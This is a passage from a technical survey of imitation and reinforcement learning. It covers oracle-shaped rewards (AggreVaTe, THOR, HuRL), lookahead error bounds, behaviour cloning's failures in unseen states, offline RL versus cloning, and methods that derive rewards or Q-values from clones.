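An earlier method already worked one step at a time. AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate, comes from Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. It extends DAgger by recording what happens after an action:

1. The current policy performs the task until a randomly chosen step.
2. The program tries some action there.
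3. The expert takes over until the end of the episode, and the program records the cost from the tried action onwards.
4. The program adds this example to the earlier ones and trains a new policy to pick the actions with the lowest recorded cost.

Ross and Bagnell explain the purpose of AggreVaTe with a car on a cliff road. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. A policy that drives off the cliff might score well, because an expert in a falling car keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to copy. AggreVaTe's training examples include the loss from the fall. With enough data and rounds, its loss is at most $H$ times the average loss per decision from mistakes that the policy class can't avoid, measured on the states that the policies reached in training.

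AggreVaTe is an imitation learning method, but unlike behaviour cloning, it trains on the learner's states and requires information about how good the alternatives to the expert's action are. Behaviour cloning uses no value estimate, so errors in a value oracle can't affect it.

The expert's values can also mislead a weaker learner. In another example, the expert takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, although a longer, safe road is available. No policy in the learner's class can stay on the narrow road. AggreVaTe still trains the learner to take it, because the recorded costs are measured with the expert driving the rest of the way.

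Later methods still look only one step ahead, but they combine several experts. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) takes the highest of the experts' values in each state and picks the action that looks best one step ahead. The learner can then do better than any single expert. But as *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) points out, the experts' value functions are usually unknown, so the learner has to estimate them, and the estimates will contain errors.

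### One step with a wrong oracle

Let $\eta$ be the oracle error, the largest difference between $\hat V$ and $V^*$ in any state. A one-step agent picks the action with the highest $r + \gamma\hat V(s')$. If the oracle is $\eta$ too low for the right next state and $\eta$ too high for the wrong one, a single choice can lose up to $2\gamma\eta$. The agent can make such a choice at every step, so its total loss is at most

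$$\frac{2\gamma\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) credits this bound to Singh and Yee. Sun and colleagues constructed an example in which the loss gets this large.

Their example has two infinite rows of states. From any state, one action leads to the next state in the upper row and the other to the next state in the lower row. Each step taken from the upper row gives a reward of 0, and each step taken from the lower row gives −1. The agent starts in the upper row and should stay there. The optimal value is 0 in the upper row and −1 in the lower row, because an agent in the lower row can move up in one step.

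Suppose the oracle gives −0.51 for the upper row and −0.49 for the lower. Its error is 0.51 everywhere, and it ranks the rows in the wrong order. A one-step agent moves to the lower row and stays there, losing 1 point per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss adds up to 99 points, against a bound of 101. Because the shaping term is potential-based, staying in the upper row would still maximise the full sum of shaped rewards. The agent goes wrong because it optimises only one term of that sum.

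### Fifty steps instead of one

Over $k$ steps, the oracle's values for the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k\hat V(s_k) - \hat V(s_0)$$

Every plan from $s_0$ has the same $\hat V(s_0)$, so only the oracle's value for the final state can distort the choice, and it has a weight of $\gamma^k$. The best-looking plan can therefore be worse than the best plan by at most $2\gamma^k\eta$. If the agent makes a new plan every $k$ steps, the losses add up to

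$$2\gamma^k\eta\,(1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma^k\eta}{1-\gamma^k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $198\eta$ for $k = 1$ and about $3.1\eta$ for $k = 50$. Most of this improvement comes from consulting the oracle once every 50 steps instead of at every step, and long $n$-step backups reduce value error for the same reason. Discounting contributes only a small part, by reducing the weight of the oracle's value from 0.99 to 0.61.

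In the two-row example, the best-looking 50-step plan stays in the upper row until its last move and then goes down, because only the oracle counts after that. An agent that carries out each plan in full loses 1 point every 50 steps, for a total of about 1.5 points instead of 99. An agent that replans after every step never reaches the last move, so it loses nothing.

For this bound, Sun and colleagues assume that one policy gives the best $k$-step sum from every state. No such policy exists for $k = 50$ in their example, because the plan made from the starting state goes down at the 50th move, while the plan made from the next state stays up at that point. Sikchi and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of the proof by having the agent carry out all $k$ steps before it plans again.

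Many planners make a new plan at every step. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that such an agent acts like a one-step agent whose value estimate has gone through $k-1$ exact backups. Each backup multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the bound becomes $2\gamma^k\eta/(1-\gamma)$. For $k = 50$ this is about $121\eta$, which is lower than $198\eta$ but much higher than $3.1\eta$. Replanning therefore has a weaker general guarantee, even though it did better in the two-row example.

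Looking one step further ahead can also make the decision worse, even when the guarantee improves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews artificial games in which deeper search leads to worse moves, mostly games with many possible moves and little similarity between neighbouring positions. Researchers have also found the effect in parts of chess, though it isn't widespread in real games.

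### The experiments with THOR

Sun and colleagues turned the idea into a policy-gradient method called Truncated Horizon Policy Search (THOR). It runs the current policy, adds up the shaped rewards over about $k$ steps after each action, and makes actions with high sums more likely. It doesn't plan with a model. With $k = 1$, it is the same as AggreVaTeD, the neural-network version of AggreVaTe that *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) introduced.

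The oracle in the THOR experiments was a value function, fitted by TD learning to recordings of an expert trained with TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The experiments compared THOR with AggreVaTeD and with TRPO on the unshaped reward, using 25 runs for each.

On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, THOR with $k > 1$ did much better than AggreVaTeD. With episodes shortened to 200 steps, random actions rarely earned any reward, and THOR with windows of 50 and 100 steps also clearly beat TRPO. On Mountain Car, AggreVaTeD had a good average, but THOR's better runs with $k = 10$ scored higher than AggreVaTeD's better runs.

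The four tasks with continuous actions, which included the simulated robots Hopper and Swimmer, needed longer windows. THOR did well on them when $k$ was about 20% to 30% of the episode, while AggreVaTeD learned very little. The demonstrations covered only a small part of these larger state spaces, so the oracle was less accurate, and the theory predicts that a less accurate oracle needs a longer window.

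The comparison with AggreVaTeD is good evidence that one step is too few when the oracle is poor. The comparison with TRPO is less fair, because the oracle came from a policy that TRPO had already trained to convergence, while the TRPO baseline started from scratch. $k$ was also tuned for THOR.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

THOR cuts the sum off after a fixed number of steps. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten it gradually by lowering the discount. Their method, HuRL, replaces the reward and the discount with

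$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s')\big], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\hat V$ is again a guess at the optimal value function, which they call a heuristic. It is as if the episode ended after each step with probability $1-\lambda$ and the agent then received the heuristic's estimate of everything still to come. The average lookahead is $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps. With $\lambda = 0$ the agent looks one step ahead, with $\lambda = 0.95$ it looks 20 steps ahead on average, and with $\lambda = 1$ it has the original task.

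Cheng and colleagues prove that the return a policy loses in the original task equals its regret plus a bias term. The regret measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the altered task, and the bias comes from solving the altered task instead of the original one. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the altered task easier to learn, which tends to reduce the regret, but it also makes the agent rely more on the heuristic.

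If the heuristic is within $\eta$ of the optimal values, they bound the bias by

$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\eta$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, this is about $35\eta$. The bound is loose. At $\lambda = 1$ it gives $\eta$, although the bias is 0, and at $\lambda = 0$ it gives $10{,}000\eta$, compared with $198\eta$ from the older one-step bound. The argument for $k$-step plans also works for stretches of random length, and gives a bound of $2(1-\lambda)\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$ for the best policy in the altered task. This bound is $9.9\eta$ at $\lambda = 0.95$ and falls to 0 as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Because the stopping time is random, the best action doesn't depend on how many steps remain in a plan, so a single policy can be best from every state.

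### A good and a bad heuristic

The toy example is a row of ten states. The agent starts in state 3 and can move left or right, and the episode effectively ends at either end of the row. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy always goes right. Halving the discount without using a heuristic makes the agent short-sighted, and it learns a worse policy.

Cheng and colleagues then tried two heuristics, the value function of the short-sighted policy and that of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the starting state, but its value function was the better heuristic. Its values follow the same trend along the row as the optimal ones, and the agent found the best policy with them even at $\lambda = 0.5$. The agent failed to do so at that $\lambda$ with the short-sighted policy's values, although it is guaranteed to find the best policy once $\lambda$ is close enough to 1.

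The heuristic's effect therefore depends on how its values differ between states. Adding 50 to all of them would change neither the bias nor the regret. The two-row oracle was harmful because it ranked the rows in the wrong order.

A random policy's values are useful in larger tasks too. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) examined benchmark tasks in which the environment sometimes repeats the agent's last action. In more than half of them, an agent that picked the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest. Many others needed only two to five steps of lookahead. These figures assume the random policy's Q-function is known, and estimating it can take a lot of data.

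In HuRL, overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. Exploration can correct initial Q-values that are too high, but the heuristic stays in the reward as long as $\lambda$ is below 1, so an overvalued state keeps attracting the agent. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic heuristics, which never exceed the optimal values. They also raise $\lambda$ during training so that the heuristic's influence fades. *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (2023) extends the approach to learning from a fixed dataset and finds the same trade-off.

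Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks with 30 runs each. For four of the tasks, they fitted the heuristic to returns recorded from policies of varying quality. HuRL generally learned faster than the same algorithm without a heuristic, though the gain on HalfCheetah was small, and on Swimmer HuRL may have settled on a worse policy. Using the same heuristic as an ordinary potential, without lowering the discount, did worse than no shaping. On Hopper, fixed values of $\lambda$ above 0.98 reduced performance. A larger $\lambda$ means less bias, so performance must have dropped because learning over a long horizon is harder.

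### Why reward errors don't cancel

None of this helps if the reward itself is wrong. Suppose the agent plans $k$ steps ahead with a reward that is off by up to $\delta$ per step, in a way that no potential explains, and with an oracle that is off by up to $\eta$. The argument for the $k$-step bound then gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma^k\eta}{1-\gamma^k}$$

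The table gives the figures for $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.2$.

| Steps of lookahead | Oracle error in one sum | Reward error in one sum | Total loss due to the oracle, at most | Total loss due to the reward, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 39.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.121 | 0.395 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.003 | 2.0 |

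Within one sum, the reward error grows with each step, while the oracle error shrinks. But an agent with a longer plan makes fewer plans, so the reward's contribution to the total loss stays the same. Looking further ahead therefore removes the error that enters through the final value without adding reward error overall. Making the task itself longer does add reward error with each extra step, up to the limit of $2H\delta$.

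The earlier bonus for standing in the last square, next to a goal worth 1 point, can mislead even an agent with a short lookahead. Suppose there is now no time limit, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and an exact oracle gives the square a value of 1. A one-step agent compares 1 point for entering the goal with the bonus plus 0.99 for standing still, so it stands still if the bonus is above 0.01. An agent that considers the whole future compares 1 point with 100 times the bonus, the discounted total for standing still forever. Its threshold is also 0.01, so with a bonus of 0.05 both agents stand still forever.

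The closer the competing policies are, the longer a sum has to be before a potential stops mattering. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give a condition for sums that stop after $H$ steps with no correction at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a potential between 0 and 100, about 530 steps are enough if the best policy is 1 point better than the next best. If it is only 0.1 points better, the sum needs about 760.

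When an oracle shapes the rewards, the one-step learner has more bias than a learner that looks further ahead, so the claim that more steps accumulate more bias is wrong. This bias does not affect cloning's targets. In the two-row example, a clone of an expert who stays in the upper row has "up" as its target at every step, whatever the oracle's values are.

### When looking further ahead does add error

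The $k$-step bound assumes that the agent can predict exactly where its actions lead. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020) drop this assumption in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They study model predictive control, in which a program uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Their bound has the same oracle-error term as Sun and colleagues' bound, a cost-error term that doesn't depend on the lookahead, and further terms for errors in the predicted next states.

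Errors in the predicted states compound along the plan. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by a total of 0.001. The terms for the prediction error then come to about 10 points for one step of lookahead, 12.5 for 50 steps and 50 for 500. With the oracle error of 0.2 from the table, looking 50 steps ahead would give a much better guarantee than looking 1 or 500 steps ahead.

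Limited data can favour a shorter horizon too. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states each and estimated a model of each task from 5 to 50 short recordings. The agents planned with various discounts but were always scored with a discount of 0.99. With few recordings, planning with a discount below 0.99, which shortens the horizon, gave better policies, and the best discount rose as the data increased. More policies can look optimal under a longer horizon, so the planner is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model.

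*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated motorway traffic. The truck planned up to five steps ahead, assuming that other vehicles would keep their current acceleration, and used a learned value function for everything after that. The average cost per step fell from 1,475 when planning one step ahead to 329 with three, then rose to 1,872 with five.

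The best number of lookahead steps is uncertain, because costs varied greatly between the 100 test episodes and a single collision accounted for over a third of the five-step cost. In tests without sensor noise, two steps had a lower cost than three (257 versus 1,015). The improvement from one step to three under noise is larger relative to this variation, and it fits the theory for an imperfect value function.

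## What does cloning miss in states and actions it never saw?

Behaviour cloning doesn't compare possible actions the way a planner does, because its loss scores only the recorded action. A planner with an imperfect model can still misjudge the actions it compares.

Suppose every square of the 100-square corridor has three doors. In square 40, red is correct, blue leads to an open side room, and green leads to a room that locks. Two clones each pick red 98% of the time, but the first picks blue the other 2% and the second picks green. Both have a logarithmic loss of 0.02 in that square. If neither makes any other mistakes, the first loses 0.04 points on average and the second loses 1.2. More demonstrations from an expert who always picks red wouldn't reveal the difference.

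The loss has no term for states that the demonstrations never reach. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out that all deterministic policies that copy the expert in the recorded states are equally likely given the data, whatever they do elsewhere. If the policy is a table, its entries for the other states stay at their initial values. If it is a neural network, training on the recorded states also changes its output in other states, because the same weights are used for all states. The clone's behaviour in a new state then depends on the network and on how closely that state resembles the recorded ones.

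### How much do the demonstrations miss?

We can calculate how often a clone should expect to meet an unrecorded state. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step $t$ with probability $p$. The chance that $N$ demonstrations all miss this state is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that it comes up in a new episode and is missing from the data is

$$p(1-p)^N \;\le\; p\,e^{-pN} \;\le\; \frac{1}{eN}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Common states are almost always in the data and very rare ones hardly ever come up, so the largest contribution comes from states that occur about once in $N$ episodes. With $|S|$ states, the total is at most $|S|/(eN)$. A clone that copies the expert in every recorded state can make mistakes only in the others, so this is also a limit on its imitation error $\varepsilon$. Substituting it into the bound $\varepsilon H^2$ gives a loss of order

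$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N}$$

Suppose that in the locking corridor with two doors per square, a random symbol in each square determines the correct door, and the rule differs from square to square. If one symbol appears in any given square only once in 10,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 demonstrations never show it in that square. A clone that guesses for the missing symbols and knows the correct door for all the others loses an average of 0.09 points in 100 squares and 0.37 in 200. If the same rule holds in every square and the policy can use this, the loss almost disappears, because 10,000 demonstrations of 100 squares contain about 100 examples of the rare symbol. This is why Foster and colleagues' linear bound requires a shared rule.

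In the worst case, even a learner that queries the expert can't improve on this order, because it can't ask about a symbol that hasn't come up. Knowing where each action leads does help. In the corridor, a learner with this knowledge can see that one door leads to the next square, where the recordings show the expert, and the other leads to a room the expert never enters. An algorithm called Mimic-MD uses this idea:

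1. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half.
2. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action after passing through a state that the first half missed.
3. It then chooses actions for the missing states so that its own frequencies, which it can calculate from the known dynamics, match these estimates as closely as possible.

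The loss is then of order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 2.8 instead of 4. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proved that no algorithm's loss can grow more slowly with the horizon if there are at least three states and the expert can be any deterministic policy. If the learner can also assume that the expert is optimal, the loss can be independent of the horizon in some small problems with a reward only at the end. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, assuming an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case.

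They also compared these rates with reinforcement learning that starts with no data and learns by interacting. Its worst-case loss is of order $\sqrt{H^3|S||A|/N}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $N$ now counts the agent's own attempts. With 10 states, 2 actions and 100 steps, reducing the worst-case loss to 1 point takes about 100,000 demonstrations or 20 million attempts, ignoring constants. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that a good teacher is much better than local reward information. However, attempts are usually easier to collect than demonstrations, and the reinforcement learner is held to a harder standard because its loss is measured against the best policy rather than the expert.

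### Tests on new mazes and new shapes

These bounds treat each state separately, whereas a network may guess correctly in a state it has never seen. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, tested this with mazes of 5 by 5 squares. The agent saw a picture of the whole maze and had to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. They used 100 mazes for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, all with different walls. The table gives the percentage of mazes that each method solved. GAIL is an adversarial imitation method, and IUPE learns from the expert's states without its actions. The methods that practised used only the training mazes to do so.

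| Method | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 37 | 6 | 2 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 |
| Cloning, trained ten times as long | 100 | 41 | 34 |
| Cloning with a ResNet-18 image network | 100 | 56 | 53 |

On the test mazes, the first four methods' scores differ by only a few mazes. Changing the network used for cloning, with the same demonstrations and the same kind of loss, had a far larger effect than changing the imitation method. This is strong evidence that the network, rather than the loss, largely determines how a clone behaves in new states. Even the best clone failed in nearly half of the new mazes after solving all the old ones, and Gavenski and Rodrigues don't think it had learned to navigate.

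They also found that common benchmarks hardly test generalisation. In Mountain Car, they recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it blindly in 100 new episodes. The replays averaged −104.87 points, better than the −110 needed to solve the task. On Hopper, an agent that looked up the nearest recorded state and copied the expert's action earned 3,530 points, compared with the expert's 3,536. A clone can therefore score well on these tasks without learning anything that would carry over to a different one.

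The choice of demonstrations matters too. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people steered a robot arm to push square and star-shaped pegs into matching holes. In one set of demonstrations, the person saw the full camera images. In the other, software hid the shape of the hole, so the person had to try different angles until the peg went in. Both sets of recordings contained the full images, and the cloning method was the same.

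The clone of the ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 20% of attempts with a plus-shaped peg and 17% with an elliptical one, neither of which was in the training data. The clone of the "blindfolded" demonstrations succeeded in 100% and 96%. It also succeeded in 96% of attempts with each of the two training shapes, compared with 71% and 67% for the clone of the ordinary demonstrations.

Blindfolded demonstrations contain more steps, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a maze game, Zisselman and colleagues gave the ordinary clone 4,600 demonstrations instead of 2,000 to match the number of steps, and it still did badly on new levels. They suggest that an expert who knows less about the particular task has to behave in a way that works on many tasks. Their bound contains a term of order $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ measures the information the demonstrator has about the particular task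 and $m$ is the number of different tasks demonstrated.

Hiding too much from the demonstrators is harmful. When their view was obscured by strong random noise, instead of only the hole being hidden, they visited almost as wide a variety of states but succeeded only 58% of the time. The clone trained on their demonstrations succeeded 21% of the time with the plus-shaped peg, about the same as the ordinary clone.

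### Reinforcement learning from a fixed recording

In offline reinforcement learning, the rewards show which recorded actions turned out well, but the data contain nothing about actions that nobody took. Q-learning can make this gap more harmful, because its target uses the highest estimated value among all actions available in the next state, including those missing from the data. The program can't check its estimates for the missing actions, and taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high.

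Suppose each state has ten equally good actions, and the estimate of each action's value has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.5 too high on average. This excess enters the target for the previous state, where taking the maximum adds another 1.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimate 20 steps earlier is about 31 too high.

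Cloning and offline Q-learning can both go wrong in states missing from the data. Offline Q-learning can also go wrong in recorded states, through actions that were never recorded there. A clone doesn't have this second problem, because the logarithmic loss lowers the probability of every action the expert didn't take in those states.

*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in IBRL, a method that learns through practice. At each step, the robot compares an action from a clone with one from a reinforcement learner and takes the one with the higher estimated value. Early in training, the value network can give very high values to arbitrary actions. IBRL normally avoids this by putting the demonstrations into the agent's memory, which teaches the network to rate the clone's actions higher. On a real peg-insertion task, IBRL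 did well with the demonstrations in memory but never succeeded without them.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data so that the agent doesn't overrate them. This can make the agent too pessimistic, and it adds no information about what those actions would do. Dodeja and colleagues tried CQL on a simulated kitchen task with 19 successful demonstrations. After 300,000 further steps of practice, it succeeded in 6% of attempts, compared with 69% for a clone that had no practice. They attribute this to the lack of failures in the data.

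### Improving the policy only once

Another remedy is to leave the maximum out of the target. The program first estimates the Q-function of the policy that made the recording, using the target $r + \gamma\hat Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action recorded in the next state. Every value in this target belongs to a recorded pair. The program then uses the Q-function to choose better actions, usually staying close to the recorded ones, without repeating the process. Researchers call this one-step policy improvement, though "one-step" means something different here than in the cloning loss or the one-step TD backup. An overestimated action can still distort the final choice, but the overestimate can't spread through the targets.

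The drawback is that the Q-values assume the agent will return to the recorded behaviour after its next action. *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* (Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) illustrates this with a maze. In a version with numbers, going up from a junction always earns 0.3 points, while going down leads to a second junction, from which the recorded agent found the 1-point goal in one episode out of five. Under the recorded behaviour, going up is worth 0.3 and going down only 0.2, so one round of improvement makes the agent go up. A second round would account for the agent's ability to choose correctly at the second junction, which makes going down worth 1 point.

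Whether this matters depends on the data. On simulated walking and running tasks, where the data included complete episodes of good behaviour, one-step improvement and cloning only the recordings with the highest returns both did about as well as full offline reinforcement learning. In mazes where a four-legged robot had to learn a route from recordings of other routes, both methods did far worse than full offline reinforcement learning.

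The explanation is stitching, which means joining parts of different recordings. Suppose some recordings start at A and others end at D, and they cross at E, but none goes from A to D. A value-based method can join the first part of one recording to the second part of another, because the value of reaching E reflects the best recorded route onwards. Ordinary cloning doesn't estimate values, so it doesn't favour that route. Stitching produces a new route, but every step of it is in the recordings, so it doesn't help with unrecorded state-action pairs.

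### When does offline reinforcement learning beat cloning?

Recordings from a good expert may contain nothing to stitch. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) studied whether offline reinforcement learning can still do better than cloning on such data. In the worst case, no algorithm can beat cloning on expert data. But reinforcement learning can have an advantage if the task has many non-critical states, where the reward makes a good action easy to identify. A robot is usually in such a state when it crosses an open floor towards a charging station, but not when it fits a plug into a socket.

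This advantage must depend on how much harm the other actions do. If almost any direction across the floor will do, a clone's mistakes there do little harm. Rewards are more useful where a wrong action does a lot of harm but is easy to recognise from the data.

Noisy data can provide such examples. Kumar and colleagues show that a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy recordings can outperform a clone of the expert, especially on long tasks. In the corridor with open side rooms, a reinforcement learner can learn from a recording with occasional wrong doors that each one adds two steps, and so avoid them. A clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies will take wrong doors just as often. Engineers can collect such data with little effort by running a clone and adding its failures to the demonstrations.

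They tested this on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games. Averaged over seven Atari games with expert data, CQL with its standard settings did no better than cloning, but it clearly beat cloning once they tuned it to avoid overfitting and underfitting. CQL improved further when they replaced some of the expert data with noisy data, without increasing the total amount. One-step improvement was sensitive to its settings and didn't do significantly better than cloning.

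With expert data, CQL did better than cloning in the kitchen test but not on Atari with standard settings. The kitchen test had only 19 demonstrations and continuous actions, while an Atari game has a small set of possible actions. The amount of tuning may also have differed. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, but the Atari results suggest that having rewards in the data is not enough by itself to make offline reinforcement learning better than cloning.

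### Practising with a reward inferred from the expert

An agent that can practise doesn't have to guess what happens in a new state, but it needs a reward to judge the result. Inverse reinforcement learning can supply one. The objective of adversarial imitation, the version that can suffer from survival bias, is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \big[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E)\big]$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return under a candidate reward $r$ between 0 and 1. The program looks for the reward that makes the learner look worst compared with the expert, and then improves the learner under that reward. If the learner keeps entering a side room that the expert avoids, the program can find a reward that is low in that room. The learner is then penalised for going there, although nobody has labelled the room.

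The bound on this approach's loss grows more slowly with the horizon than cloning's, but it also shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the part of the loss due to having only $N$ demonstrations at order $H\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$, ignoring logarithms. The table compares this with $|S|H^2/N$ for cloning, with $|S| = 10$ states, $|A| = 2$ actions and $H = 100$ steps. It omits constants, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

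| Demonstrations | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

Adversarial imitation therefore has the better guarantee when demonstrations are scarce or the task is long, provided the agent gets enough practice. GAIL's results in the maze tests don't contradict this, because GAIL could practise only in the training mazes and so had no experience of the walls in the new ones.

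### An expert's log-probabilities are a shaped reward

One way to reduce the practice that adversarial training needs is to start it from a clone. In earlier experiments, this helped little because the policy quickly got worse. Xu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which still starts out random and can make a good policy lose what it has learned. They therefore derive the initial reward from the clone as well.

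They assume a soft-optimal expert, who doesn't always take the best action but takes better actions exponentially more often. For such an expert,

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $Q$ and $V$ are versions of the optimal value functions that include a bonus for acting randomly. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

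$$\ln \pi_E(a \mid s) \;=\; r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] - V(s)$$

This is the task's reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with $V$ as the potential. If one action is worth 2 points more than another, the expert takes it about 7.4 times as often, and the two log-probabilities differ by exactly 2. By the telescoping argument, using these log-probabilities as rewards gives the same ranking of all policies as the task's reward.

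Cloning and this kind of reinforcement learning therefore use closely related quantities. Cloning maximises the average of $\ln\pi_\theta$ over the expert's states and actions, while reinforcement learning with the new reward maximises the sum of $\ln\pi_E$ over the learner's states and actions. Unlike in cloning, the learner has to deal with the consequences of its own actions during training.

In practice, the expert's probabilities are unknown, so the method, CoPT-AIL, uses the clone's instead. It trains a clone, uses it as the starting policy and its log-probabilities as the starting reward, then continues with ordinary adversarial training. Xu, Chen and colleagues argue that compounding error doesn't spoil this reward, because the program evaluates it on single state-action pairs instead of running the clone for a whole episode.

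That argument holds near the expert's states. In a state absent from the demonstrations, the clone's log-probability is as much a guess as its action. The guarantee reflects this, because the error from the starting reward is proportional to $C$, the ratio Spencer and colleagues used to measure covariate shift. The bound is useless if the clone reaches a state the expert never visits, though later practice may still correct the reward.

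On eight simulated control tasks, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods. On four of them, including Cartpole Swingup and Finger Spin, it came close to the expert with much less practice. Starting from a cloned policy but a random reward was about as slow as starting from scratch. This supports the explanation that the reward was the main limit on learning speed, although each method was run only three times.

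### Extracting Q-values from a clone

Dodeja and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate a Q-function for the clone itself. Their method, Q2RL, assumes that the clone's probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that they set to 1. This gives

$$\hat Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\ln\pi_{BC}(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(s)$$

where $\pi_{BC}$ is the clone and $\mathcal{H}(s)$ is its entropy, a measure of how random its choice is in that state. To estimate $V$, the robot runs the clone for 50 to 100 episodes in simulation and records the returns. The entropy term ensures that the Q-values average out to $V$ over the clone's choices.

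Only $V$ comes from experience of the task's reward. The differences between actions come from the clone's probabilities, so their accuracy depends on the assumption behind the formula. In the corridor with three doors, if the clone picks blue and green 1% of the time each, the formula gives them the same Q-value, although blue loses 2 points and green loses 60.

The method therefore supplements these values with those of a second Q-function, which a reinforcement learner keeps updating during practice. The clone and the learner each propose an action. The robot evaluates the clone's action with the extracted Q-function, which stays fixed, and the learner's action with the learner's own Q-function, then carries out the action with the higher value.

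On the kitchen task, success rose from 69% for the clone to 91% after 300,000 steps of practice, while IBRL reached 50%. On real robots, one to two hours of practice raised success to 100% on peg insertion and to 3.75 times the clone's rate on a pipe-assembly task. Each of these results comes from 20 trials.

A third real task tested unfamiliar states directly. The clone had learned to pick up parts from bins that held one object each. In the test, each bin held two, in new positions. Practice doubled the success rate. In typical runs, the robot used the clone's actions to move between the bins and the learner's actions to grasp the parts, the part of the task that had changed.

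Performance fell sharply when the robot used one Q-function to evaluate both actions. With two separate Q-functions, starting the learner's from the extracted values gave about the same success as starting it at random. The researchers kept the extracted values mainly because they made early practice safer.

Staying close to the clone also held Q2RL back on a simulated door-opening task, where it succeeded 87% of the time and a competing method, WSRL, succeeded every time. But WSRL had learned to exploit the simulator with movements that wouldn't work on a real robot. The demonstrations partly protected Q2RL from this kind of error in the training reward.

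### Does an inferred reward work under new conditions?

An inferred reward can in principle be more useful than a clone when the task changes. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers on a road network. A clone trained on drivers heading for one destination must be retrained for another, whereas a reward that captures which roads drivers prefer can be used to plan a route to any destination.

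Their experiments show that this doesn't happen automatically. They took the final rewards from a standard adversarial method and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did much worse than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the agent ended with a negative score.

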